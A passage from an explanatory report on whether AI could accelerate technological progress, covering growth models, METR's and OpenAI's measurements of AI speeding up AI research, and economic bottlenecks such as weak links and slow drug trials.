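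How much effort does a century in a decade take? MacAskill and Moorhouse use the idea production function with λ = 0.75 and β = 2.4, so they do allow for ideas getting harder to find. They calculate that total research effort would have to grow at least 600-fold over the decade, or roughly double every year. In their conservative scenario, training runs stop growing and no software feedback loop takes off, but AI effort still grows fivefold a year. That comes to ten million-fold over the decade and produces more than 300 years of progress. (A later passage says ten billion-fold, which doesn't match their own table.)

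This forecast doesn't need premise 5. Research effort grows because companies buy more chips and improve their software, and it would grow even if the new technology did nothing to help research. A century of progress in a decade is also compatible with growth that later slows down, so rejecting the idea of an intelligence explosion isn't enough to reject the forecast.

### Ideas and experiments

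The growing difficulty of finding ideas doesn't refute premise 1, but it does mean that research effort has to grow faster than the difficulty. The main dispute is whether β would be the same for AI. Aghion and colleagues separate two reasons why research gets harder. One is the burden of knowledge, which means that scientists have more to learn before they can contribute. An AI that can take in far more of the literature may escape much of this. The other is that researchers have already found the best ideas, and AI "would not change what is in the pond". Estimates of β from human research combine the two effects, so they may overstate how quickly research would get harder for AI, but nobody knows by how much.

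Premise 2 is easier to attack because research also needs laboratories, materials and time, and adding minds may achieve little once those run short. Amodei compares this to an air force that hires more pilots when it has run out of planes. He suggests estimating the "marginal returns to intelligence" in each field, meaning how much being smarter would help and how soon.

MacAskill and Moorhouse offer several replies to the objection that the need for experiments would limit progress. The slowest field doesn't have to hold back the others, so mathematics and computing could advance quickly even if particle physics stalled. AI researchers could get more out of existing data and replace some experiments with simulations. And if experiments were what limited progress, it would be worth spending the equivalent of millions of years of thought on choosing and analysing them.

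They also estimate the size of the problem. They give thinking a weight of 0.7 in research, based on labour's share of American research spending, and physical inputs a weight of 0.3. If physical inputs didn't grow at all, the initial jump in thinking would have to be 3.7 times as large and its later growth about 43% faster. They round this up to a tenfold increase in the growth in thinking required over the decade, from about a thousandfold to ten thousandfold. Their conservative scenario still exceeds that by a factor of a thousand.

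That calculation is less reassuring than it looks, because its formula assumes that enough extra thinking can always make up for missing equipment. If some experiments are weak links, meaning that research cannot do without them, no amount of thinking will replace them. We can't tell which is right from spending shares measured when thinking was expensive. The reply about slow fields also has a gap, noted in a footnote in the paper. A field that advances very fast can shrink as a share of the economy, and its progress then counts for less in the average.

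### Minds, copies and loops

The problem with premise 3 is that PASTA is vague. Its definition includes speeding up science but doesn't specify by how much. Computers already do calculations and simulations that once took rooms full of people, and a scientist from 1900 might say that machines had taken over most of the job, yet growth did not explode. Automation could go from 90% of research to 99%, and then to all of it, while growth stays close to its usual rate.

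Karnofsky accepts part of this. An appendix to *The Most Important Century* lists full automation as a weak point, because the series says too little about how complete the automation must be. He still thinks some degree of automation would bring progress faster than anything yet seen, though he doesn't claim to have proved it. Formal models have often avoided the question by assuming full automation. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) notes this assumption in earlier work on explosive AI research and proposes studying the speed of automation instead, which people can observe now.

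Even perfect copies may at some point have nothing useful to do until another researcher's result comes in. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* objects that standard growth models let research be split up without limit, so doubling the number of researchers always speeds up progress by the same proportion, even when there are already trillions of them. The article nevertheless concludes that an explosion is probable.

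MacAskill and Moorhouse test a version of this objection in a footnote, which weakens their argument more than anything in their main text. They suppose that growth depends on the logarithm of research effort, so that each tenfold increase in effort adds the same fixed amount to growth. Multiplying effort by ten million then raises growth from 1.5% a year to 19.6%, about 13 times the old pace, before accounting for ideas getting harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade "no longer seems clear" under this assumption.

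Research by Ekerdt and Wu suggests that about half of the apparent diminishing returns from adding human researchers (the "stepping on toes" effect) comes from a fall in average ability, since the most able people become researchers first. Copies of an AI would avoid this decline because the millionth is as good as the first. The copies could also get smarter as well as more numerous. A commenter in LessWrong's discussion *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace* complains that Amodei seems to assume a million AIs will stay slightly smarter than the best humans for five to ten years, and sees no reason for progress to stop there. Amodei expects AI to improve itself, but thinks the world outside the computer will limit what the extra intelligence achieves.

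A feedback loop alone is little evidence for premise 5. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, released in 1959. It saved researchers time, including those at Xerox who were designing the next photocopier, so it technically helped to improve photocopiers. Progress in photocopiers did not explode, because the time saved was tiny compared with the work the next improvement required.

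Ord also shows that most models give too little weight to the time each loop takes. Computer scientist Ray Solomonoff imagined in 1985 that AI researchers would take over the work of doubling computer speeds. If the first doubling took two years, the researchers would then think twice as fast and finish the second in one year, the third in six months, and so on, with speed becoming infinite after four years. This happens only because the time per loop shrinks towards zero. If each loop takes at least some minimum time, only a finite number of loops fit into any finite period, and a singularity is impossible however large each improvement is.

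Real loops differ greatly in how long they take. An AI can rewrite the software tools around it in seconds, but better methods for training a new model take months to develop, and a successor to today's most advanced chip-making machines could take decades. Ord expects the fast loops to run out of improvements soon if nothing else changes. He thinks that in a plausible explosion, growth would accelerate as machines replaced people in the loop, continue at a very fast but steady rate for a time, and then plateau. Growth would never become infinite on this path, but it could still be frighteningly fast for a few years.

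### What follows if the premises hold

If premises 1 to 4 hold, and research can use a vast number of new minds, then technology advances very quickly for a time. With MacAskill and Moorhouse's parameters, this means at least a century of progress in a decade. If premise 5 also holds strongly enough for λφ to exceed β, progress accelerates until something outside the model stops it, such as the minimum time for a loop or the limits of computing hardware. The argument includes no dates, because its timeline starts only when AI can replace human researchers.

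It also does not establish that AI would become better at everything. Ord points out that most recent models track the efficiency of AI software, and that even unlimited computing power might not help much where there is no clean way to score an answer, which is the case in much of science.

The five premises also don't determine which technologies would arrive, or whether the useful ones would come first. The formula treats technology as a single number, A, which could double through cures for disease or through better weapons. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect both, and they wrote their essay mainly to urge people to prepare for the dangers.

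## Whether AI is already speeding up AI research

If AI can speed up research, the effect should appear first in AI research itself. Nearly all of this work happens on computers, where researchers write code, train models and measure the results without having to mix compounds or wait for patients. A better coding model can also help build its successor, whereas a better chemistry model does little for the people who build chemistry models. Because AI research is such a favourable test, finding no effect here would make an effect in drug discovery surprising, but a large effect here would be only weak evidence of one there.

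### How strong the loop has to be

Cunningham and colleagues model a feedback loop in which better algorithms make an AI model more capable for the same computing power, a more capable model adds to research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. They ask whether the acceleration is self-sustaining, meaning that progress would keep getting faster even if staff and computing power stopped growing. They avoid asking whether the loop is "recursive self-improvement", because some writers use that term for any technology that helps to improve itself and others only for one that needs no people.

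A loop is only as strong as its steps multiplied together, so the condition is

return to research × effect of capability on research effort × effect of algorithms on capability > 1

Each factor is an elasticity. The first is the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. According to a 2024 estimate, algorithms become about three times as efficient each year, the same rate that MacAskill and Moorhouse use. AI companies' staff and the computing power they use for experiments have also grown about threefold a year, so the first factor is 1.

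The third factor is the best measured. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Judging from past AI models, tripling efficiency adds about seven points to the score, which makes the third factor 6.5 in the model's units.

There is almost no direct evidence on the second factor, so Cunningham and colleagues calculate that it would have to be about 0.15 (1 ÷ 6.5). This means each extra point on the index must make research about 15% more productive, as if the company had 15% more staff and computing power. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research about 15% more productive.

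They then make a rough estimate of the actual gain. In February 2025, when Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet, studies had not clearly shown that AI sped up engineering. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher, and Anthropic's engineers have since reported that Claude makes them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points works out to about 9% per point, well below 15%.

That 9% is probably too high for the period it covers. Cunningham and colleagues think the engineers very likely overestimated their gain, and faster engineers don't shorten the time experiments take to run on chips. But the 9% is an average over more than a year, and the effect seems to be growing. The move from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the move from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The gain at the end of the period could therefore be above 9% even if the average is below it.

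### Narrow and broad capabilities

An AI could satisfy this condition without becoming more useful outside the lab. Cunningham and colleagues call abilities that help find better algorithms "narrow" and those that raise output in the wider economy "broad", and the loop depends only on the narrow ones. They think a narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term. It would probably extend to other work whose answers a computer can check, including mathematics and much of programming, while fields where answers are harder to check would lag behind.

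The division isn't strict. A system working only to raise benchmark scores might discover, say, how to learn from far fewer examples, which would help with almost everything. Cunningham and colleagues offer the division as a simplification, and nobody has measured how much narrow progress helps in other areas.

Even when AI speeds up part of AI research, the speedup can run out. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However efficient that process becomes, the total computing power needed can't fall by more than half. Sometimes the limit is lower still, because code that already runs at 50% of a chip's potential can only get twice as fast. Cunningham and colleagues call the result a growth spurt, in which progress accelerates for a while, then slows to the pace set by whatever AI can't improve.

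How much AI appears to speed up research depends on which part of the work researchers measure, as an internal test at Anthropic shows. The company regularly asks new models to make a piece of training code run faster. Tom's Hardware reports that Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025 and that the unreleased Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Progress on this one task was probably much faster than the overall improvement in Anthropic's models.

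### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

The best evidence on the overall rate comes from METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that tests AI models. According to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, METR is funded by donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, though AI companies give it free access to their models. Anthropic invited METR to examine the company's internal data from August 12 to October 29, 2026.

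In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published on November 5, 2026, most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not be surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times. The team saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, training metrics, and figures on computing power and staffing, and interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees, but did not try the unreleased models.

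The public part of the case rests mainly on Anthropic's own version of the Epoch index. Anthropic's scores on it have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The interval understates the uncertainty. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that it covers only the uncertainty in each model's score and leaves out the choice of which models to include. Building an index also requires an assumption about how the difficulty of its tasks is distributed. Other reasonable assumptions give estimates from 1.1, which would mean almost no acceleration, to 2.9, and METR found that most of them fit the data about equally well.

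METR was more confident that the acceleration did not come from training compute, the computing power used to train models, because compute had not started to grow any faster. It tentatively estimates that AI assistance accounts for about 80% of the current acceleration. Combined with the 1.9 figure, this means AI added about 0.7 of the old pace and everything else about 0.2. But the 80% is a judgement, and Anthropic's staff disagreed about the share. One researcher told METR that hiring was probably the biggest factor. METR thinks causes other than AI probably played a large part in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

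The interviews do suggest how AI could have this effect without doing research by itself. According to Brinsa, one researcher said that AI had made it practical to test many more ideas. Coding one idea used to take a day or two, so staff skipped some experiments. Staff said AI mostly speeds up research by assisting people, although METR saw signs that fully autonomous work would soon matter more. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. However, METR's view of possible bottlenecks changed several times as it learned more, and Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR has little confidence in this conclusion.

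### What Anthropic kept back

Anthropic had the right to redact anything not already public, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose where the redactions mattered but not what Anthropic had removed. METR concedes that readers therefore have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and would show other companies how to go faster. That worry is reasonable, but a company that only wanted to keep a commercial advantage would make the same argument. McCandlish agreed with many of METR's conclusions and wrote that AI was speeding up Anthropic's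 research, "but it's hard to say exactly how much".

Anthropic's statements had slightly understated the speedup in its data. Its public risk report in August said that AI had made research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that Anthropic added in the private version, which METR read, that it might plausibly exceed that factor, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. The difference between 1.97 and 2 is trivial, but Anthropic treats a doubling as significant. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

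Anthropic's usual tests could not have settled the matter. According to Benzinga (2026), the company admitted in August that its most concrete evaluations were saturating, so better models no longer scored noticeably higher. METR has had similar trouble with public models. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities are also becoming harder to measure.

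### Is it the whole frontier, or one company?

Doubts about Anthropic's numbers go back to April 2026, when it announced Mythos Preview and reported a large jump on its index. The technology writer Ramez Naam was among those who doubted the size of the jump. It could be misleading for several reasons. A company might tune its models to the tests it uses most, so that they do better on its own index than on others. Mythos might simply have been a much bigger model, in which case the jump would not recur. Or Anthropic might have been catching up after a slow start.

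METR's data count against the second explanation. The unreleased models that Anthropic trained between July and October continue along the steeper line, which makes it hard to argue that there was a single step up at Mythos and no change in the rate of progress before or after it. Mowshowitz (2026) concedes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that one could argue this from the public models alone. Including the unreleased models raised the estimated acceleration to 1.9, from 1.7 in an earlier Anthropic document. If training compute had not begun to grow faster, bigger training runs can't be the main reason for the acceleration.

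The third explanation holds up better. Lorica reports that the acceleration fell from 1.9 to 1.4 when METR included models from other companies. METR also says it might be overestimating the acceleration because Anthropic's progress was unusually slow between 2023 and 2025. So a good part of the doubling may reflect how slowly Anthropic was improving before, and the frontier as a whole has probably accelerated less than Anthropic has. However, the 1.4 figure shouldn't be taken as the effect of AI on research, since other companies may use AI less effectively, and outsiders have no data on their unreleased models.

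METR can't rule out tuning to tests, because the estimate relies on an index that Anthropic maintains and that consists largely of tasks with clear answers. Companies can't raise their revenue by tuning to benchmarks. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* finds that the combined revenue of frontier companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The apparent acceleration reflects Anthropic's rising share of the total, since Anthropic had been growing tenfold a year and OpenAI three- to fourfold. Revenue doesn't depend only on capability, but this pattern also suggests that Anthropic's trend is a poor guide to other companies' trends.

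### OpenAI's figures

*Research acceleration*, which OpenAI published on November 18, 2026, reports the company's own data on its coding agents, AI systems that do programming work on their own. The agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%.

These are real assignments, which is an advantage over benchmark questions, but researchers choose which ones to give to the agents. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports OpenAI's warning that part of the improvement may come from changes in that choice. If researchers learned what the agents were good at and delegated more of it, the agents would succeed more often even without better models, whereas the figures would understate the improvement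 if researchers started handing over harder work.

Success also depends heavily on the task. Agents completed 79% of assignments to monitor a training run, 35% of those to launch one, and 25% of those to write code for the systems that run finished models. These completion rates don't account for the time people spend fixing the agents' work. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* reports that work which looks complete can contain mistakes that take a lot of effort to correct, and that researchers still find fault with the agents' research judgement and planning.

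Most of the main ideas still came from people. Researchers who worked on GPT-6 Astra, released in September, credited people with every central idea they named. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, researchers working on pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) said they had developed some ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. One said his idea had started to work well only after Codex suggested a change. Researchers working on later training and on safety monitoring still credited people with all of their ideas.

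*ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), an article on the Russian site iXBT, gives the nearest thing to a measure of how much faster OpenAI's models are improving. On OpenAI's internal version of the Epoch index, frontier models have gained 16.4 points a year since August 2025, compared with Epoch AI's estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. That is 17% faster, but the comparison is rough because the figures come from different versions of the index and overlapping periods. The increase is much closer to the factor of 1.4 that METR found with other companies included than to a doubling.

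Inside OpenAI, by contrast, the median researcher used about $2,400 worth of agents a day in October, at the prices OpenAI charges customers, which was 62% more than in September. Agents worked the equivalent of 5.7 eight-hour days for every researcher each day, 11 times as much as in May. Progress did not grow nearly as much. In its earlier report *Research acceleration* (2026), from September, OpenAI had predicted that bottlenecks would keep overall progress from growing as fast as its measures of activity.

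### Why researchers overestimate the help they get

In October, Anthropic's staff said in informal Slack polls that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, this was double what they had reported a few months earlier with Claude Mythos 5. Yet METR estimated that the company was progressing only about twice as fast as before.

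People are bad at judging how much time a tool saves them. METR showed this in a 2025 randomised trial, whose abstract appears in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. Sixteen experienced programmers brought 246 real tasks from software projects they had worked on for an average of five years. For each task, METR decided at random whether they could use AI. The programmers expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards believed it had cut it by 20%, but they took 19% longer when they could use it.

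The slowdown in that trial was measured with tools from early 2025 and is now out of date. When METR repeated the experiment with newer tools, the results suggested a speed-up, but the experiment had become difficult to run because many programmers no longer wanted to work without AI. Some declined to take part, and others held back the tasks on which they most wanted to use it, so the results probably understated the benefit. The 2025 trial is still useful because it shows how badly programmers can misjudge AI's effect on their speed. They thought they were working 1.25 times as fast as they would without AI, but they were working 0.84 times as fast, an overestimate by a factor of about 1.5.

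An error of that size would only reduce 12 to 8, so most of the gap must have other causes. The poll was also a poor measure because staff voted with emoji reactions. In its review of Anthropic's February risk report, METR (2026) had already criticised a more formal company survey for its small sample, coarse answer options and the framing of its questions. METR also found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no".

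The polls also asked about each person's own work. Suppose that staff work takes up half the time between one model and the next, and waiting for training runs takes up the other half. If AI really made the staff 12 times as fast and the waiting stayed the same, the whole process would go only 1.85 times as fast. The even split is invented, but it shows that a twelvefold gain in staff members' own work and a twofold gain for the company can both be true.

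People may also count time saved on work they would never have done otherwise. If an agent takes an hour to write a tool that would have taken a person a week, it has saved a week only if someone would otherwise have written the tool. Counts of code have the same problem. Anthropic's engineers were contributing about eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had in 2024, and Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* calls this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the gain in productivity.

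Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* proposes a stricter meaning for such claims. A fourfold gain should mean that the company would be just as happy with no AI and technical staff who did everything four times as fast, including meetings and thinking. The author thought it very unlikely that Anthropic's AI was worth that much.

OpenAI asked a similar question and got much smaller answers. It asked 101 research staff what they would give up for three months to keep their coding agents. The median answer was 40% of their team, or 30% of its computing power. If 60 people with agents are worth 100 without them, each person is about 1.7 times as productive with agents. These are still opinions from people who had never had to make the trade, but thinking about what they would give up seems to have made their estimates more cautious.

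### Algorithms and computing power

Outsiders can't observe a company's algorithms, so they estimate how much of a model's improvement came from computing power and attribute the rest to algorithms. If they overestimate the computing power, they will underestimate how much the algorithms contributed. METR had Anthropic's own data on training compute, but there is little public data on models released since 2024. Cunningham and colleagues cite two estimates, 3.5-fold and tenfold a year, of how fast algorithms improve across the whole process of building a model.

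Even the higher figure would not show that AI is automating research. Algorithms were improving quickly long before AI could help, and algorithmic progress includes ideas from people as well as from Claude.

Chips still matter because researchers need computing power to find better algorithms. By one estimate, OpenAI used about 10% of its research computing power in 2024 for final training runs and the rest for experiments. Some improvements also help mainly in large training runs. According to another estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite, pretraining efficiency improves 1.5-fold a year for small models and 2.5-fold for frontier models, so new algorithms might bring smaller gains if computing power stopped growing.

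### Do the measurements fit the 9% estimate?

Following a single improvement around the loop shows why a doubling is consistent with the finding that the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

At 9% a point, the three factors in the condition multiply to about 0.56. (A fourfold gain over 16 points is 0.087 a point on the logarithmic scale that the model uses, and 0.087 × 6.5 is 0.56.) Suppose that new staff and chips produce one unit of progress. The better AI that results produces another 0.56 units, which lead to a further 0.32, and so on. The total is

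1 + 0.56 + 0.56² + … = 1 ÷ (1 − 0.56) ≈ 2.3

If staff and computing power keep growing at a steady rate, progress will therefore settle at about 2.3 times the pace it would have had without the loop, rather than keep accelerating. Acceleration becomes self-sustaining only when the product reaches 1, because the sum then has no limit.

The same formula can be used to estimate the gain in research effort from the change in pace. A pace 1.9 times the old one implies a gain of about 7.5% per point if AI caused all of the speedup, and just under 7% if AI caused 80% of it. The figure of 1.4, which includes other companies, implies about 4.5%, and the top of METR's interval, 2.8, implies about 10%. All of these are below 15%, and most are a little below 9%, as one would expect if Anthropic's engineers had overestimated their gain.

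Some of this agreement may be luck. Progress takes time to reach its new pace after the loop strengthens, so if that happened only recently, these figures may be too low. The two sources also aren't fully independent, because Tom Cunningham, the model's lead author, works at METR.

A bigger problem is that the 15% threshold depends on the estimate that algorithms become three times as efficient each year. If the tenfold estimate were right and everything else stayed the same, the return to research would be about 2.1 instead of 1, and the threshold would drop to around 7%. A gain of 9% would then be enough for self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort has probably been growing more than threefold a year, which would push the threshold back up. OpenAI reported in July that the share of its research computing power devoted to running coding agents had grown 100-fold in six months.

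The trend in the polls is also a reason for caution. If each point added 15%, research effort would double after about five points, which would take less than four months at OpenAI's rate of 16.4 points a year. Anthropic's staff reported a doubling of their own productivity within a few months. Their answers are far too imprecise to show that the company has reached the threshold, and personal productivity is not the same as research effort. But whatever inflated the first poll presumably inflated the second, so the growth between them may be more reliable than either poll's result.

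Company budgets offer a check that doesn't rely on people's opinions of their own productivity. If a company spends its money efficiently, the share of its research budget spent on running AI models as researchers shows how much its research depends on them. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates from 2023 which imply that improving a model by one index point helps about as much as running 16% to 35% more copies of the old one. For one point to add 15% to total research effort, running AI models as researchers would have to take up at least half the research budget, and nearly all of it if the 16% figure is right. Those estimates are old, and Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on the actual share. OpenAI's median researcher now uses about $600,000 of agents over 250 working days at list prices, so the share is no longer negligible, but the company also spends heavily on chips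 for experiments, which lowers the share.

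## Bottlenecks between faster research and faster progress

AI companies can test most of their ideas on a computer, but a team developing a drug has to wait for cells to grow, patients to enrol and regulators to decide. Better thinking shortens few of those waits, so some economists expect AI to speed up technological progress far less than it speeds up individual research tasks.

A weak link is a task that holds back everything else. Conversable Economist's *Growth Effects of AI Modest for a Decade or Two at Least* (2026) recounts that Michael Kremer built an economic model on this idea in 1993, partly inspired by the space shuttle Challenger. Challenger exploded in 1986 because cold weather had made its rubber seals brittle, and the quality of its other parts made no difference.

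### How slow tasks limit the whole

Suppose AI takes over tasks that account for 80% of a project's time and does them ten times as fast. A project that used to take 100 days now takes 28, with eight for the AI's tasks and 20 for the rest, so it goes about 3.6 times as fast. Even if AI did its tasks instantly, the project would still take 20 days, so it can go at most five times as fast.

Engineers call this Amdahl's law. Economists can get the same numbers from a more general formula, which also covers cases where more of one task partly makes up for less of another. For example, a chemist with better simulations may need fewer experiments.

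The elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), measures how easily people can make that swap. If one task becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people do σ% more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0 the tasks come in fixed proportions, like left and right shoes. Let output start at 1, and let AI multiply the productivity of a share s of the tasks, weighted by cost, by x. Output then becomes

(s · x^((σ−1)/σ) + 1 − s)^(σ/(σ−1))

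When σ is below 1, the exponent on x is negative, so the first term shrinks towards zero as x grows. The remaining term sets the limit:

greatest possible output = (1 ÷ (1 − s))^(σ/(1−σ))

At σ = 0.5 the exponent is 1, so with s at 80% the limit is 1 ÷ 0.2, or 5. Other values of σ give very different limits for the same 80%:

| σ | Output if AI is ten times as fast | Output if AI is infinitely fast |
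|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 3.6 | 5 |
| 0.75 | 5.4 | 125 |
| 1 | 6.3 | no limit |

The limit rises steeply as σ approaches 1 and disappears at 1, because enough of one task can then make up for any shortage of another. For a tenfold improvement, the choice of σ changes the result by a factor of about three, but it matters much more if AI becomes thousands of times better than people at part of the work.

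MacAskill and Moorhouse's calculation about experiments gave thinking a weight of 0.7 in research and physical inputs a weight of 0.3, and in effect set σ at 1. With the same weights and σ = 0.5, even infinite thinking would raise research output only 3.3-fold if physical inputs didn't grow. Their scenario of a century of progress in a decade needs research effort to grow 600-fold. Physical inputs would grow too, but most of that increase would then require more laboratories and equipment as well as more thinking.

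### Growth from automation since 1950

In the March 2026 version of *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Charles Jones and Christopher Tonetti set σ at 0.3. They base this on studies of how easily firms replace workers with machines. Most of the estimates fall between 0.3 and 0.7 and should, if anything, overstate σ. Spending on computers also suggests a low figure. A chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s, yet the share of American business income that goes to computers has fallen from about 4.3% around 2000 to 3.0%. If computing could easily replace other inputs, firms would have spent a growing share of their money on it as it got cheaper.

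In the model, either people or machines can do each task, and firms switch to machines once machines are cheaper. To estimate how much past growth came from these switches, Jones and Tonetti needed to know which tasks machines had taken over, and when. They considered hiring research assistants to review the literature but used ChatGPT's Deep Research tool instead. It listed essential tasks in each industry and estimated how far machines had taken over each one, decade by decade. By its estimates, machines did about a third of the tasks in American private business in 1950 and 81% in 2023.

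They also had to assume that the tasks firms automate next have, on average, higher labour costs than the other tasks people still do. They defend this assumption with Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines tend to be good at what people find hard, such as complicated sums, and bad at walking or handling objects.

On these assumptions, machines have improved at their tasks at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people have at theirs. Jones and Tonetti estimate that if machines had kept improving after 1950 but had never taken over another task, private business would have lost 87% of its productivity growth between 1950 and 2023. Machines would have improved at the same third of tasks, while the other two-thirds limited output.

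The 87% figure depends heavily on ChatGPT's estimates. If automation was only half as fast as ChatGPT estimated, the minimum gap between machines and people would fall from 3.6 percentage points a year to 0.1, and the method would no longer show that automation contributed much. In their January 2026 version, Jones and Tonetti called using ChatGPT the "weak link" in their results. The 87% is less sensitive to σ, though it still falls to 57% if σ is 0.1.

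For the future, they let automation speed up research as well as production. New ideas improve machines, better machines raise output, and some of the extra output pays for more research. They run this loop with two sets of numbers:

- If automation continues as it has in private business since 1950, growth rises from 2% a year to only 2.5% by 2075. Income per person in 2060 is 13% higher than it would have been with steady growth.
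- If machines everywhere improve as fast as they have in the computer industry, growth starts at 4.2%, passes 6% by 2030 and nears 10% by 2040. Income becomes infinite around 2060, unless some essential tasks always need people.

The two results differ so much because they fall on opposite sides of the threshold for explosive growth. With the usual estimate of how fast ideas get harder to find (a β of 3), growth explodes only if a 1% rise in technology raises research effort by more than 3%. If the share of tasks that need people shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it, research effort rises by about 2.85% in the slow version and about 6.2% in the fast one. Growth in the slow version still climbs towards 19% a year, but it takes generations to get there. Weak links slow even the fast version, which takes about 40 years to explode despite being at twice the threshold.

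These models' near-term predictions are equally sensitive to σ. Conversable Economist reports a calculation from Charles Jones's essay *A.I. and Our Economic Future* in which AI replaces all cognitive labour, which makes up half of the economy's inputs. With a σ of 0.2, GDP rises by only 19%. At 0.5 the same change would double GDP, and at 0.75 it would multiply it by eight. The 19% figure therefore depends mostly on σ, which economists have estimated from machines that could do far less than AI can.

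### The returns to intelligence in different fields

Benjamin Jones's *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (2025) models Amodei's idea of "marginal returns to intelligence". In the model, the speed-up depends on the share of research tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how strongly the remaining tasks limit overall progress.

In this model a laboratory has a fixed budget, which it can move from tasks that AI has made cheap to tasks that are still expensive. At σ = 0.5, which Benjamin Jones uses for his main examples, the limit works out as

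greatest possible speed-up = 1 ÷ (share of the budget that AI cannot affect)²

The square comes from two gains. If AI does 80% of the work infinitely well, the project goes five times as fast, as before. The laboratory can also now spend its whole budget on the remaining 20%, which makes the project another five times as fast, for a total of 25 times. The second gain is possible only where money can buy more of the slow task, such as by paying for a second microscope. More spending would not shorten a study that has to wait for mice to age.

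About two-thirds of American research spending goes on people and a third on everything else. If AI made everything in that third infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. But much of that third is buildings, materials and instruments. If AI can improve only half of it, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

Progress would speed up far more if AI took over researchers' own tasks. If AI did a quarter of those tasks infinitely well, on top of perfecting all the machines, progress could be up to four times as fast. If it did 90% of them, progress could be up to 225 times as fast. That figure still assumes perfect instruments, and if half of the non-labour spending stayed as it is now, the limit would drop to about 18 times. To make progress ten times as fast, AI would have to take over roughly half of researchers' tasks, however well it performs the ones it already does.

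Benjamin Jones expects the largest gains in pure mathematics and software design, where nearly all the work is thinking, and much smaller ones in drug development and particle physics. He argues that AlphaFold made one important step of drug design vastly more productive but did not by itself speed up the whole process much.

As evidence for a σ of 0.5 in research, Benjamin Jones cites an earlier study of his with Mohammad Ahmadpoor, which covered hundreds of scientific and technical fields and found about this value in the typical one. But that study looked at how the abilities of team members combine, and machines may combine with people differently. Jones also notes that his computer takes a minute to invert a matrix that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet economics has not advanced at anything like that rate.

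Slow progress in one field also limits the gains from progress in others. People who survive cancer can still die of heart disease, so curing either disease alone would raise life expectancy less than progress against that disease would suggest. Benjamin Jones calls this a double bottleneck, since slow tasks limit each field and slow fields limit the economy. He adds that much smaller accelerations would still matter enormously. If productivity growth rose from 1.8% to 2.6% a year, living standards would be about 50 times as high after 150 years.

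### From a molecule to a medicine

Medicine has some of the slowest steps of any field. In *Why AI will not speed up science (yet)*, Blekhman lists delays in biomedical research that occur long before a drug reaches pharmacies. A grant takes 12 to 18 months from application to award, and the application may fail. Breeding mice with the right genes takes many months, and some experiments have to wait for the mice to grow old. Ethics reviews, safety reviews and legal negotiations over data sharing add more months. If reading the literature and forming hypotheses take up 5% of a project's time, doing them 100 times as fast shortens the project by less than 5%.

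Three phases of human trials follow. Phase I mainly tests whether the drug is safe in a small group. Phase II is the first real test of whether it works, and Phase III tests it in a large group. According to KSL's *AI companies run virtual drug trials*, the industry spends about $140 billion a year on these trials, and regulators approve only around 12% of candidates, a rate that has barely changed in decades.

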